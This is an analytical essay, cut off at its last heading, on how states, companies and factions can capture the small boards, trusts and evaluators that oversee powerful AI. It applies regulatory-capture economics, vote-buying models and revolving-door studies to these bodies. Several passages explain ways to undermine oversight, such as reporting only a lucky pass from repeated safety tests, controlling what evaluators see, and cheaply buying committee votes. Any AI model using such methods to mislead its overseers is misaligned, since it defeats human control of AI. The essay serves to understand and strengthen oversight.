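# How states, companies and factions capture the small bodies that oversee powerful AI

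## What AI oversight bodies are and what it means to capture one

An AI oversight body is a small appointed group with formal power to approve, stop or direct the development or use of powerful AI, or to choose the people who do. Company boards, trusts and safety committees are the main examples today. Some writers also propose stewardship councils, small bodies that would direct or supervise superhuman AI on humanity's behalf. Capture is a worry because these bodies have so few members that whoever can influence a handful of people may be able to steer a technology that affects everyone.

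In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had all the legal power it needed to stop the company. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article written in the days after the dismissal, a majority of directors could add or remove members, and the board was "answerable only to itself". Within a week Altman was back in the job, and only one of the six people who had been on the board remained. OpenAI (2024) announced in March that Altman would rejoin the board.

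One decision that did stick was OpenAI's choice in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But the company announced the choice as its own. Even if OpenAI's safety committee was involved, management was also willing to hold the model back, so the decision doesn't show that the committee could block a release management wanted.

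An oversight body's formal power is what the rules allow it to decide. Its effective power is what it can decide and uphold, which depends a good deal on people outside the body, such as staff who might resign or investors who might withhold money. A captor (the state, company, investor group or faction that exerts the influence) can target formal power by changing who votes, or target effective power by getting decisions blocked or reversed without changing the votes.

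### The bodies and their powers

OpenAI has two oversight bodies, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, which has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Directors of such a corporation must balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the original restructuring plan, says that only the Foundation can hire directors, but that its right to fire them is not exclusive. The coalition also says the Foundation has the right to halt a model's release. The Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practice across the whole group.

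Formally, this is about as strong as an oversight body gets, but its weakness is that the overseers and the overseen are mostly the same people. Eight directors, including Altman, sat on the Foundation's board at the restructuring, and seven of them also joined the company's board. They largely defer to Altman, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, though outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. The eighth director, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, can attend all of the company's board meetings but has no vote there (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two heads of banks, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its own board and the safety committee, but like Kolter he is only an observer at the company.

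Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of share that lets its trustees choose directors. In 2023, Anthropic described the design as an experiment, with five trustees who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, counted four trustees and one vacancy in October 2026.

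*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, says the trust can halt company decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, examines the charter as it stood before the planned stock-market listing and describes a less direct power. The trust receives advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and would presumably have to act through the directors it elects. It elects four of the seven, but one of those four seats was empty at the time and the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust did not have a majority in practice.

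Evaluators are a borderline case of an oversight body. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute does the same for the British government, and METR, a nonprofit, does similar work. None of these three can forbid a release on its own authority. They matter because a board or ministry that does have that power needs someone to tell it what the model can do, so a captor who shapes the evaluator's findings has less need to control the decision itself.

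In the table, the sizes of the OpenAI bodies add the 2026 appointments to earlier membership lists and assume that nobody has left.

| Body | Size | Who appoints it | What it can block | Who funds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | About 11 directors | Its own members | Safety decisions; it can also replace the company's directors | The Foundation, which held 26% of OpenAI Group in October 2025 |
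| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | About 5, all from the Foundation board | The Foundation board | Release of a model | The Foundation |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5 seats, 4 filled in October 2026 | The trustees; Anthropic's board chose the first five | Acts mainly through the directors it elects | Anthropic's 2023 announcement names no payer |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A government office | The Commerce Department | Nothing in its own name | US government |
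| UK AI Security Institute | A government office | The UK government | Nothing in its own name | UK government |
| METR | A nonprofit's staff | Its own board | Nothing; it publishes findings | Mostly donations |
| Stewardship councils (proposed) | A handful of people | Unsettled | Uses of superhuman AI | Unsettled |

### Where the idea of capture comes from

Economists and political scientists developed the idea of capture by studying railways, airlines and trucking. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" and not, as commonly believed, to protect the public. The state can coerce, which no firm can, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hamper substitute products and fix prices. Keeping out rivals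 is often more useful than a subsidy, because new entrants would share the subsidy. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

Stigler tested his theory statistically on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take short-haul freight from the railways. The theory predicted looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the theory and shows who gained, but it doesn't establish who brought the limits about. Legislators who cared only about farm incomes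 and road damage would have produced a fair part of the same pattern. Texas and Louisiana provide cruder but more persuasive evidence. They capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. People came to associate the phrase with it later. A sympathetic critic writing on ProMarket, an economics site, thinks Stigler claimed far too much with the words "as a rule".

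### A test for capture

Later scholars often copied Stigler's method and inferred capture from the fact that an industry had benefited. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. On their definition, capture has happened when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Whoever alleges it has to do three things:

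1. Give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the special one.
3. Show that the captor intended the shift and acted on that intent, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Many accusations of capture fail the third requirement, proof of intent. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the new railway commission to lean towards the railways' view as it aged. Meanwhile, it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted.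 They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest thing to a full demonstration of capture in the United States, yet they find proof of intent elusive even in that case.

The first requirement is nearly as hard to meet for AI bodies. Carpenter, writing on ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes that legislators passed. For a company's overseers, the nearest equivalent is the charter or stated mission. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Both are so broad that a competent lawyer could defend almost any decision under them. Narrower promises make a better measure. Fortune reported that OpenAI has committed itself to putting safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. Directors would plainly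 breach that commitment if they approved a release over documented safety objections to meet a sales target.

A party captures an AI oversight body when it deliberately steers the body away from its mandate and towards the party's own interest. A body that faithfully carries out a bad mandate is not captured in this sense.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the public loses something to the special interest but still gains from the regulation on balance. In the same book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter think that most and perhaps all regulatory systems are weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is far less common. So evidence that a company has some influence over its safety committee does not show that everyone would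 be safer without the committee. But a committee that never stops anything may be worse than no committee if its existence reassures legislators, because nobody then sees the need for a better one, as Olney understood about the railway commission.

The captured agencies that Stigler described kept competitors out. People who follow AI policy worry more that capture will make rules too weak, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak regulation or none, but most did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The sample is small, and the interviews record expert opinion at a time when there was little regulation to capture.

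### Influence that is not capture

In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) uses data on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to make the case that people who lose an argument are quick to call the process captured. An accusation of capture from a rival AI company, or from a campaign group whose proposal failed, therefore needs the same scrutiny as the alleged conduct.

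Honest persuasion gives members reasons and evidence that they can check. Suppose a developer shows a government evaluator that a test for dangerous biological knowledge had counted harmless textbook answers as dangerous. The evaluator reruns the test and the score falls. The developer sought this result, but the evaluator is now closer to the truth. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and a view of what is going on. The case is harder when only the developer can rerun the test.

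Lawful accountability can look like capture by a state. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring and changed the private board's plans. The agreement with California kept Kolter, the safety chair, off the for-profit board. This was accountability rather than capture, because supervising charities is part of an attorney general's job and separating the safety chair from the company's board moved the Foundation towards its mandate.

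A safety committee may mistakenly clear a dangerous model because the tests missed the danger. The company may profit from the error, but Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture if the company did nothing to cause it. Outsiders often cannot tell such errors from capture. Financial regulators missed investment fraud and toxic loans while their staff were moving between Washington and Wall Street, and Carpenter and Moss say capture is plausible but unproved in such cases.

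### Who the captors are and what they do

Stigler described industries capturing the state. When a private board controls a strategically important technology, the state may instead be the captor, and it can use coercion. Companies and their investors want to sell products and earn a return, and a company's own overseers work closely with people who share that aim. Factions are groups inside an organisation that act together for a shared interest or belief, such as founders, employees with shares, or staff with a common view of AI risk. A faction can push for more caution or less. Carpenter and Moss note that some activists may value safety more than the public does. If such people steered a board away from its mandate, it would be as captured as if investors had done so.

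The least conspicuous means is to supply the information, jobs and money that members need. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named agenda-setting most often, in 15 of 17 interviews, and information management in 9. Another such means is the revolving door, the movement of people between an overseer and those it oversees. Kahn reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. The move alone is not evidence that any decision of the trust changed.

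Staff, investors or a whole company can threaten to leave if a decision stands. Members may then back down even though they still think they were right, as in the economic models that Carpenter and Moss describe, where a public-spirited regulator gives way for fear of political or legal retaliation. A captor who can appoint and dismiss members doesn't need to change anyone's mind. Coercion is mostly a tool of states. Wei and colleagues left bribes and private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States. That seems fair for ordinary lobbying, but less so for a dispute over a strategic technology.

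A captor can also bypass the body. Banks have done this by choosing the legal form that put them under the least strict regulator. An AI company could describe a new model as a minor update that needs no approval, or make the decision in a meeting that the safety committee does not attend. The committee's members would keep their seats and votes but would not get to decide the question.

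## Why a small committee can be cheap to influence

Whoever captures a committee usually has far more to gain from its decision than any one member of the public has to lose. In 1971 Stigler estimated that America's oil import quotas cost the public $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, or about $25 for each of some 200 million people. The quotas were worth as much to refiners as $2.5 billion in cash, about half what the public lost. But with so little at stake for each person, hardly anyone had a reason to spend even a day learning about the quotas.

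Stigler took part of this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). When lobbying benefits a whole group, each member would rather leave the work and expense to the others. A small group with a lot at stake overcomes this problem more easily than a large, scattered one. An AI company that wants its safety committee to approve a release doesn't have this problem, because it can lobby without relying on others. A bad release would put nearly everyone at risk. Each person might lose much more than $25, but would still have almost no chance of changing the outcome alone.

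Olson's argument explains why the captor will outspend the public, but it doesn't cover how much the captor has to spend. For a committee, that amount can be surprisingly small.

### Paying an overseer to keep quiet

Someone who wants to capture an overseer may only need it to hide evidence, not invent it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a chain that runs from Congress through a regulatory agency to a monopoly firm. The firm knows whether its costs are naturally low or high, but Congress doesn't, and Congress has to pay the firm enough to keep it going. A low-cost firm can therefore pose as a high-cost one, make less effort and keep the difference. The agency sometimes learns the firm's true costs. It cannot invent a finding, because Congress would ask for the evidence, but it can hide one and report that it learned nothing.

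Suppose a low-cost firm gains $100 million from the agency's silence. It would spend up to that amount to secure it, but the agency would receive much less than the firm spends, because bribes risk prosecution and favours are a poor substitute for cash. If the firm has to spend $4 to provide a benefit the agency values at $1, its best offer is worth $25 million to the agency. Congress must then promise the agency at least $25 million for producing the evidence. In general, the reward must be at least the firm's gain from silence divided by the amount it spends to give the agency a dollar's worth of benefit.

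Congress can also make the agency's silence less valuable to the firm. In the model, when the agency has found nothing, Congress offers any firm that reports high costs a contract closer to reimbursement, with less reward for cutting costs. A firm then gains less by posing as high-cost. The drawback is that firms whose costs really are high also put less effort into cutting them. At the extreme, Congress refuses to deal with high-cost firms, which leaves the agency with no discretion and no information worth hiding.

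The same choice arises if a company's board replaces Congress, an evaluator replaces the agency and a model's developers replace the firm. An evaluator that finds a dangerous capability could report it or describe the tests as inconclusive. The board could reward the evaluator for reporting dangerous capabilities. Or it could block the release of any model whose tests are inconclusive. The developers would then gain nothing from the evaluator's silence, but the rule would also hold back some safe models.

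Laffont and Tirole also found that a group has more power over the agency when it benefits from Congress being uninformed, because the agency's only power is to hide information from Congress. The pressures from groups with opposed aims can add up. In one version of the model, an environmental group wants less production and the firm wants more profit, but both do better if Congress stays uninformed. These results assume that Congress serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification, and which is an even bigger assumption for a company board that includes the chief executive.

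### Five votes for five dollars

One would expect five people to cost more to corrupt than one. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that they can cost less.

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote. A captor wants it to approve a proposal that would make each member lose an amount L. Without a bribe, all five would vote no. The captor promises each member L plus one dollar for a yes vote that is decisive (the proposal would have failed without it), and one dollar for a yes vote that isn't. The table shows one member's payoff, counting both the payment and the loss.

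| Yes votes among the other four | What happens to the proposal | Member votes no | Member votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Fails either way | 0 | $1 |
| 2 | Passes only with this member's vote | 0 | −L + L + $1 = $1 |
| 3 or 4 | Passes either way | −L | −L + $1 |

Voting yes leaves each member a dollar better off in every row, so all five vote yes. Once four members have voted yes, no single vote is decisive, so the captor never has to pay anybody L. If L is $1 million, the captor pays $5 in total and the members are together almost $5 million worse off. Paying three members what they stood to lose would have cost about $3 million, and even a single person with sole power over the decision would have wanted $1 million.

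The scheme works because each member controls only a small part of the outcome, and therefore only a small part of their own loss. Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't help the five members, because each still gains a dollar by breaking the agreement, whatever the others do. Dal Bó shows that the result holds for a committee of any size and for any voting rule short of unanimity, so the votes in this model would be cheap even if the committee were large. A small committee helps the captor in ways the model leaves out, since there are fewer people to approach in private and fewer who might report the offer.

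Few captors will offer a contract quite like this. The contract matters less than the belief it creates in each member that their own vote will change nothing, and a captor can create that belief in other ways. According to testimony discussed in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) gives the example of a chief executive who wants something from the board. If directors expect the decision to go through anyway, small favours may be enough to win their support.

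Louis-Sidois and Musolff also show that capture can be cheap even when the captor pays nothing extra for decisive votes. In their main example, three members vote by majority, and each has a private loss equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The captor offers a flat bribe for a yes vote and wants to be certain of winning. If it bribes only two members, it needs both votes, so it must pay each the maximum loss of 1, for a total of 2.

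Now suppose it bribes all three, and each member votes yes if their loss is below some cutoff v. The chance that a given member is decisive is then 2v(1 − v), so a member whose loss is exactly v has an expected loss of 2v²(1 − v) from voting yes. This expected loss is at most 8/27, when v is two thirds. A bribe slightly above 8/27 therefore wins over everyone, and three such bribes come to about 0.89, less than half the price of two members. By the same formula, a committee of five costs about 1.04 and a committee of 25 about 2.06, so having five times as many members only roughly doubles the price.

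These claims are hard to check against real spending. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) asked why there is so little money in American politics, given what is at stake, and argued that campaign contributions are mostly a form of participation rather than a way to buy policy. Dal Bó offers costless capture as another possible explanation, and cites figures suggesting that some interest groups receive benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spend. Low spending fits both explanations, so an AI company's low spending on its overseers is only weak evidence that it has little influence over them.

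### What raises the price

The price in Dal Bó's main case stays near zero only if the captor can see how each member voted, the members believe the captor's promises, and voting yes does not itself harm them personally.

If the ballot is secret, the captor sees only the result, so it can pay only for that. It then has to offer slightly more than L to each of three of the five members, which raises the price from almost nothing to about 3L. But secrecy is hard to keep in a group this small. A unanimous count reveals every vote, and when the vote is split, a friend in the room may tell the captor who voted which way. Dal Bó found that complicated offers tied to the vote count could in principle bring the price back down, although the captor would have to make them publicly. A committee that relies on secrecy should probably keep the count secret as well.

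Members have to believe that the captor would pay the large promises, even though the captor expects never to have to. If exactly three members voted yes, all three would be decisive and the captor would owe them a little over 3L in total, a debt no court would enforce. The scheme therefore suits rich captors who expect to deal with the same kind of body again and want a reputation for keeping their word. Governments and the biggest AI companies fit this description well.

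Voting yes may also harm a member whatever the result, for example by troubling their conscience or damaging their reputation. If c is the money needed to compensate a member for this harm, the captor must pay about 4c, because it needs four yes votes to make sure that none is decisive. (If c were more than three times L, it would be cheaper to buy three members outright for L + c each.) With L at $1 million and c at $200,000, the captor pays about $800,000.

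Members can lose reputation individually only if the public knows how each of them voted, which a secret ballot prevents. In Dal Bó's model, the public therefore blames the whole committee when a bad proposal passes in secret. Every member then stands to lose L + c, and the captor has to compensate three of them, for a total of $3.6 million in the same example. Open votes make capture cheaper here, but they let the public remove only the members who voted the wrong way, so the committee should become more honest over time. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure from individual accountability is "strong and well advised".

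Pressure on AI oversight bodies may often be strong without being well informed, because outsiders can rarely judge a release decision without seeing the test results. If customers, staff or investors reward directors for voting yes, then c is negative and publicity partly helps the captor.

Members can also protect themselves by changing the voting rule. If approval must be unanimous, every yes vote is decisive, so the captor has to pay the full 5L. Dal Bó considers a committee that can switch to unanimity by a secret vote after hearing the captor's offers. If the switch needs all five votes, the captor can prevent it by compensating one member, which costs about L. If any one member can force the switch, the captor has to compensate all five. But then each member can veto anything, which Dal Bó thinks would make a real committee quite ineffective.

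### When two buyers compete

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two buyers competing for votes. The first puts together a majority, and its rival then gets a last chance to break it. In this model, the first buyer usually does better to buy extra votes than to pay for only a bare majority.

Suppose the five members have no view of their own, and the rival will spend up to 60 to block the proposal. The first buyer has to pay members enough that breaking the majority would cost the rival slightly more than 60.

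| Members the first buyer pays | Members the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 180 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 | 120 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 100 |

A buyer who pays only three of the five members has to protect each one against the rival's whole budget, because losing any of them loses the majority. If the buyer pays all five, the rival has to spread the same budget over three people. Paying extra members saves less if the members dislike the proposal, because each one then wants more money for voting against their own view. If each wants 30 more, paying three, four or five members costs 270, 240 or 250 in total, so four is cheapest. If each wants 70 more, a bare majority of three is cheapest.

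Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, had students in Zurich play the two buyers. The students bought oversized majorities, as the theory predicts, and most differences between scenarios went in the predicted direction, but its predictions of the exact number and size of the bribes were not very accurate. In one scenario where winning was expensive, about a third of the first buyers offered nothing. Computers cast the members' votes, so the experiment is evidence about how people buy votes, not about whether a real director would sell one.

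In Dal Bó's model, a captor can get a five-member committee's approval for almost nothing, whether four members vote yes or all five do, so a lopsided vote is poor evidence that the members decided independently.

Competition between buyers gives the committee some protection. In the example, the cheapest majority costs 100, whereas a lone captor might have paid almost nothing. But by Olson's reasoning, the public will seldom be the rival buyer. A competing AI company might be, for its own reasons, but Dal Bó notes that even a small cost of entry can keep a second buyer out.

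### What a few captured members do to the committee's judgement

A captor that can't get a majority may still do a lot of damage. A main reason to have a committee is that several people's judgement is better than one person's, an argument Dal Bó traces to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each of five members independently reaches the right answer 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The table shows the chance of a right decision when a captor makes some members vote the wrong way.

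| Committee | No member captured | One captured | Two captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | 84% | 65% | 34% |
| 25 members | 98% | 97% | 95% |

With one captured member, the committee of five does slightly worse than one honest member deciding alone. With two, the committee decides correctly only if all three of the others are right, so it is right about half as often as that one honest member. The captor would need eight or nine members of the committee of 25 to do as much harm.

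James Madison and others argued for larger assemblies because they are harder to capture. Size is a good defence against someone who can reach a fixed number of members, but it may make things worse if they can reach a large share of whoever is appointed. Two fifths of a committee of 25 is ten members, and with ten captured the majority is right only about 13% of the time.

The 84% is probably too high for a real safety committee. Its members mostly read the same evaluation reports, so when a report is wrong they tend to be wrong together. But a captured member does harm only when the captor wants the wrong answer, which on a small body might be one or two decisions a year.

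### How voting rules change the target

How many members a captor needs also depends on whether it wants the body to act or to do nothing. On a nine-member stewardship council where every member votes, a captor needs the following numbers to be sure of getting its way.

| Votes needed to approve | Members needed to force approval | Members needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
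| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

Members who already agree with the captor count towards these totals, so it has fewer others to influence. A higher threshold makes approval harder to capture but easier to obstruct, so the outcome when the council fails to decide matters a great deal. If a developer may not deploy a system until six members approve it, a captor that wants deployment needs six members, but it needs only four if the developer may go ahead unless six vote to stop it. Unanimity defeats Dal Bó's scheme when the danger is a bad approval, but it lets the captor succeed with a single member when the danger is a failure to act, such as not shutting down a system that is causing harm.

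### Conviction, friendship and fear

These models assume that every member can be bought, but some can't. If two of the five will vote no whatever the captor offers, the captor needs all three of the others. Each of their votes is then decisive, and the price in Dal Bó's scheme rises from almost nothing to 3L. One such member isn't enough to raise the price, because the other four can all vote yes without any of them being decisive. Conviction can also help the captor, since a member who sincerely believes faster release is better for the world will vote for it without payment.

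Laffont and Tirole list personal relationships among the ways a firm can influence its regulator. Another is to avoid criticising the agency in public, which works because officials like a quiet life. Laffont and Tirole's model converts all of these into a sum of money. That may be reasonable for a favour, but it is less convincing for the trust that comes from a personal relationship. A director who has worked with a chief executive for years may simply believe what the chief executive tells the board about an AI model, and would be offended at the suggestion of a bribe.

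Threats change the cost of influence more than either of the factors above. *'Plata o Plomo'*, whose title means "silver or lead", covers both bribery and punishment. A captor who bribes a lone decision-maker has to pay when the bribe works, but one who makes a threat spends money only if it fails and has to be carried out. A captor who can make threats therefore doesn't need Dal Bó's method of promising large bribes for decisive votes, and a successful threat leaves no payment for an investigator to trace.

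## Dependence on the overseen company for information, jobs and money

A company can influence its overseers without bribes or threats, because they often need things that only the company can supply. A safety committee deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the model can do, and it learns most of this from the company's staff. The committee's members and advisers may hope to work for the company one day. Outside evaluators testing the model may rely on the company for fees, computing power or office space.

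Of the three, information is the hardest for an overseer to do without. The company chooses which version of the model evaluators get, how long they can test it and which internal results they see. It can use those choices to mislead them without saying anything false. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a certain safety test by luck. If the company runs the test five times, it has about an 83% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can report without mentioning the other runs. A rule that blocks release when tests are inconclusive wouldn't help unless the overseer knew about those runs, because the reported pass looks conclusive on its own.

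The prospect of a job can affect an overseer's decisions years before anyone offers one. An evaluator who expects to apply to the company might go easy on it to stay on good terms, but might also work harder to build the skill and reputation that get people hired. In theory, the prospect of a job could therefore weaken or strengthen oversight.

Money influences oversight partly by affecting which evaluators get hired. If a company picks and pays its own evaluator, one that reports serious problems may not get the next contract. Lenient evaluators then end up with most of the work, even if every evaluator reports its findings honestly.

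### What studies of AI policy have counted

Most of the evidence about AI itself concerns the lobbying of governments, not the boards and committees that oversee a company from within. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 law paper, describes the basic problem: policymakers know they lack expertise, and they get it from dominant technology companies with their own interests. In 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts often named advocacy (13 interviews) and academic capture (10), as well as agenda-setting and information management.

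Information management mostly meant withholding information. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another said that companies could answer official inquiries slowly and incompletely, and that they publicised responsible uses of AI to suggest that regulation wasn't needed. Agenda-setting is harder to object to because it often involves offering help. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can always produce more of them. A safety committee is at a similar disadvantage if it lets the developer decide which tests count.

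Companies can capture academics by giving them research money and the use of computers that universities can't afford. A company doesn't have to change any academic's mind because, as the same staffer noted, it can support people who already agree with it. Those academics may be sincere, but officials who look for independent advice will then hear the company's view more often than they otherwise would. Advocacy happens through routine meetings, dinners and briefings, and industry does most of it. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

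The interview counts show how many interviews treated a mechanism as important, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Each expert saw a table of mechanisms before saying which ones mattered, so the counts partly reflect the table. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, and only two of the interviews were with current or former congressional staff. The experts said little about capture through the design of oversight institutions, and none thought companies were attempting it at the time.

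In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common involved narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and what they call elusion of law, which includes violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

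That ranking may depend as much on what journalists can find out as on actual influence. A reporter can easily quote an executive who complains about red tape, but will rarely learn that a company left a bad test result out of a briefing. The count probably misses many of the less visible kinds of influence, which matter most for a small committee.

Neither study can show how much companies changed any outcome, because neither compares what officials decided with what they would have decided without the influence. A lobbying campaign that failed completely could still come up in several interviews and a dozen newspaper articles.

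### What the prospect of a job does

Researchers have found better comparisons in other fields. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether an invention gets a patent. Many examiners leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications. Until then, they judge applications from firms they might like to join. Their supervisors have to approve each decision, but this is mostly a formality. The office assigns applications within each technical speciality almost at random, so examiners can't pick out the easy cases from a favourite firm.

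Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. Their data covered just over a million applications, of which 63% succeeded. They could compare how an examiner treated a future employer with how the same examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that employer. In the strictest comparison, which accounts for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms doing well with every examiner, the difference was about 8.5 percentage points.

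Several further results make it less likely that examiners approved a firm's applications and later went to work there just because they admired its work. Examiners who joined a firm had also been more generous, by about 5 percentage points, to other firms in the same postal district, where they could easily have applied as well. They favoured firms near the university they had attended, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The extra patents also seem to have been worse, since those that examiners granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

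Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding between examiners and firms, or even a social norm, would produce the same pattern as explicit deals. So the study is strong evidence that the prospect of a job sways decisions, but much weaker evidence of capture in the strict sense, which requires that the firms intended to sway them.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, found nearly the opposite among trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, by whether the case led to criminal proceedings as well, and by whether the SEC charged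 the company's chief executive personally.

SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. When a lawyer's future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than in the middle, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive. These firms apparently want people who know how to fight an SEC case, and lawyers can show that they do by pursuing cases hard.

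The study covers only what happened after the SEC filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have dropped a case before then, and the SEC doesn't release the data needed to check. deHaan and colleagues also found weaker enforcement, though only on some measures, among lawyers who joined specialist firms after working in Washington and among those whose new firms already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts may matter more than courtroom skill in such places.

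The two studies can be reconciled. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how much examiners favoured the firms that later hired them. deHaan and colleagues measured how tough the SEC's lawyers were on accused companies, but those lawyers went to work for law firms, not for the companies. A lawyer could therefore be hard on the accused and impress a future employer at the same time.

Only a few companies build the most powerful models, so an AI evaluator's likeliest future employer may be the company whose model is being tested. Credit-rating analysts who join a company they used to rate are in a similar position. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, Cornaggia and colleagues found in 2016 that such analysts had given their future employers higher ratings, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. In 2015, Kempf found roughly the same among another group of analysts, who were also more accurate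 overall.

A lot probably depends on why the company is hiring. An AI company that wants to find flaws in its own models has good reason to recruit the evaluator who found the most. If it wants influence in government, an official who has made no enemies in the industry will be more useful. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about how much the revolving door already mattered in AI policy. Some expected it to matter more once there were rules to enforce, partly because few credible AI policy experts are free of industry ties. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

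People also move from companies to the bodies that oversee them, as Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, did when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a smaller dataset, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not.

Reviews of the wider research reach no general conclusion. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) called the research inconclusive on whether the revolving door weakens the SEC's staff, and *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) finds that the answer varies by agency. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think their results are enough to justify restrictions on later jobs, which might discourage talented people from joining the patent office and remove a reason to work hard there. A similar study of AI oversight bodies would also be very difficult, because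 the patent study relied on a million decisions and a safety committee may make only a handful a year. No statistical test could establish whether the prospect of a job at Anthropic affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

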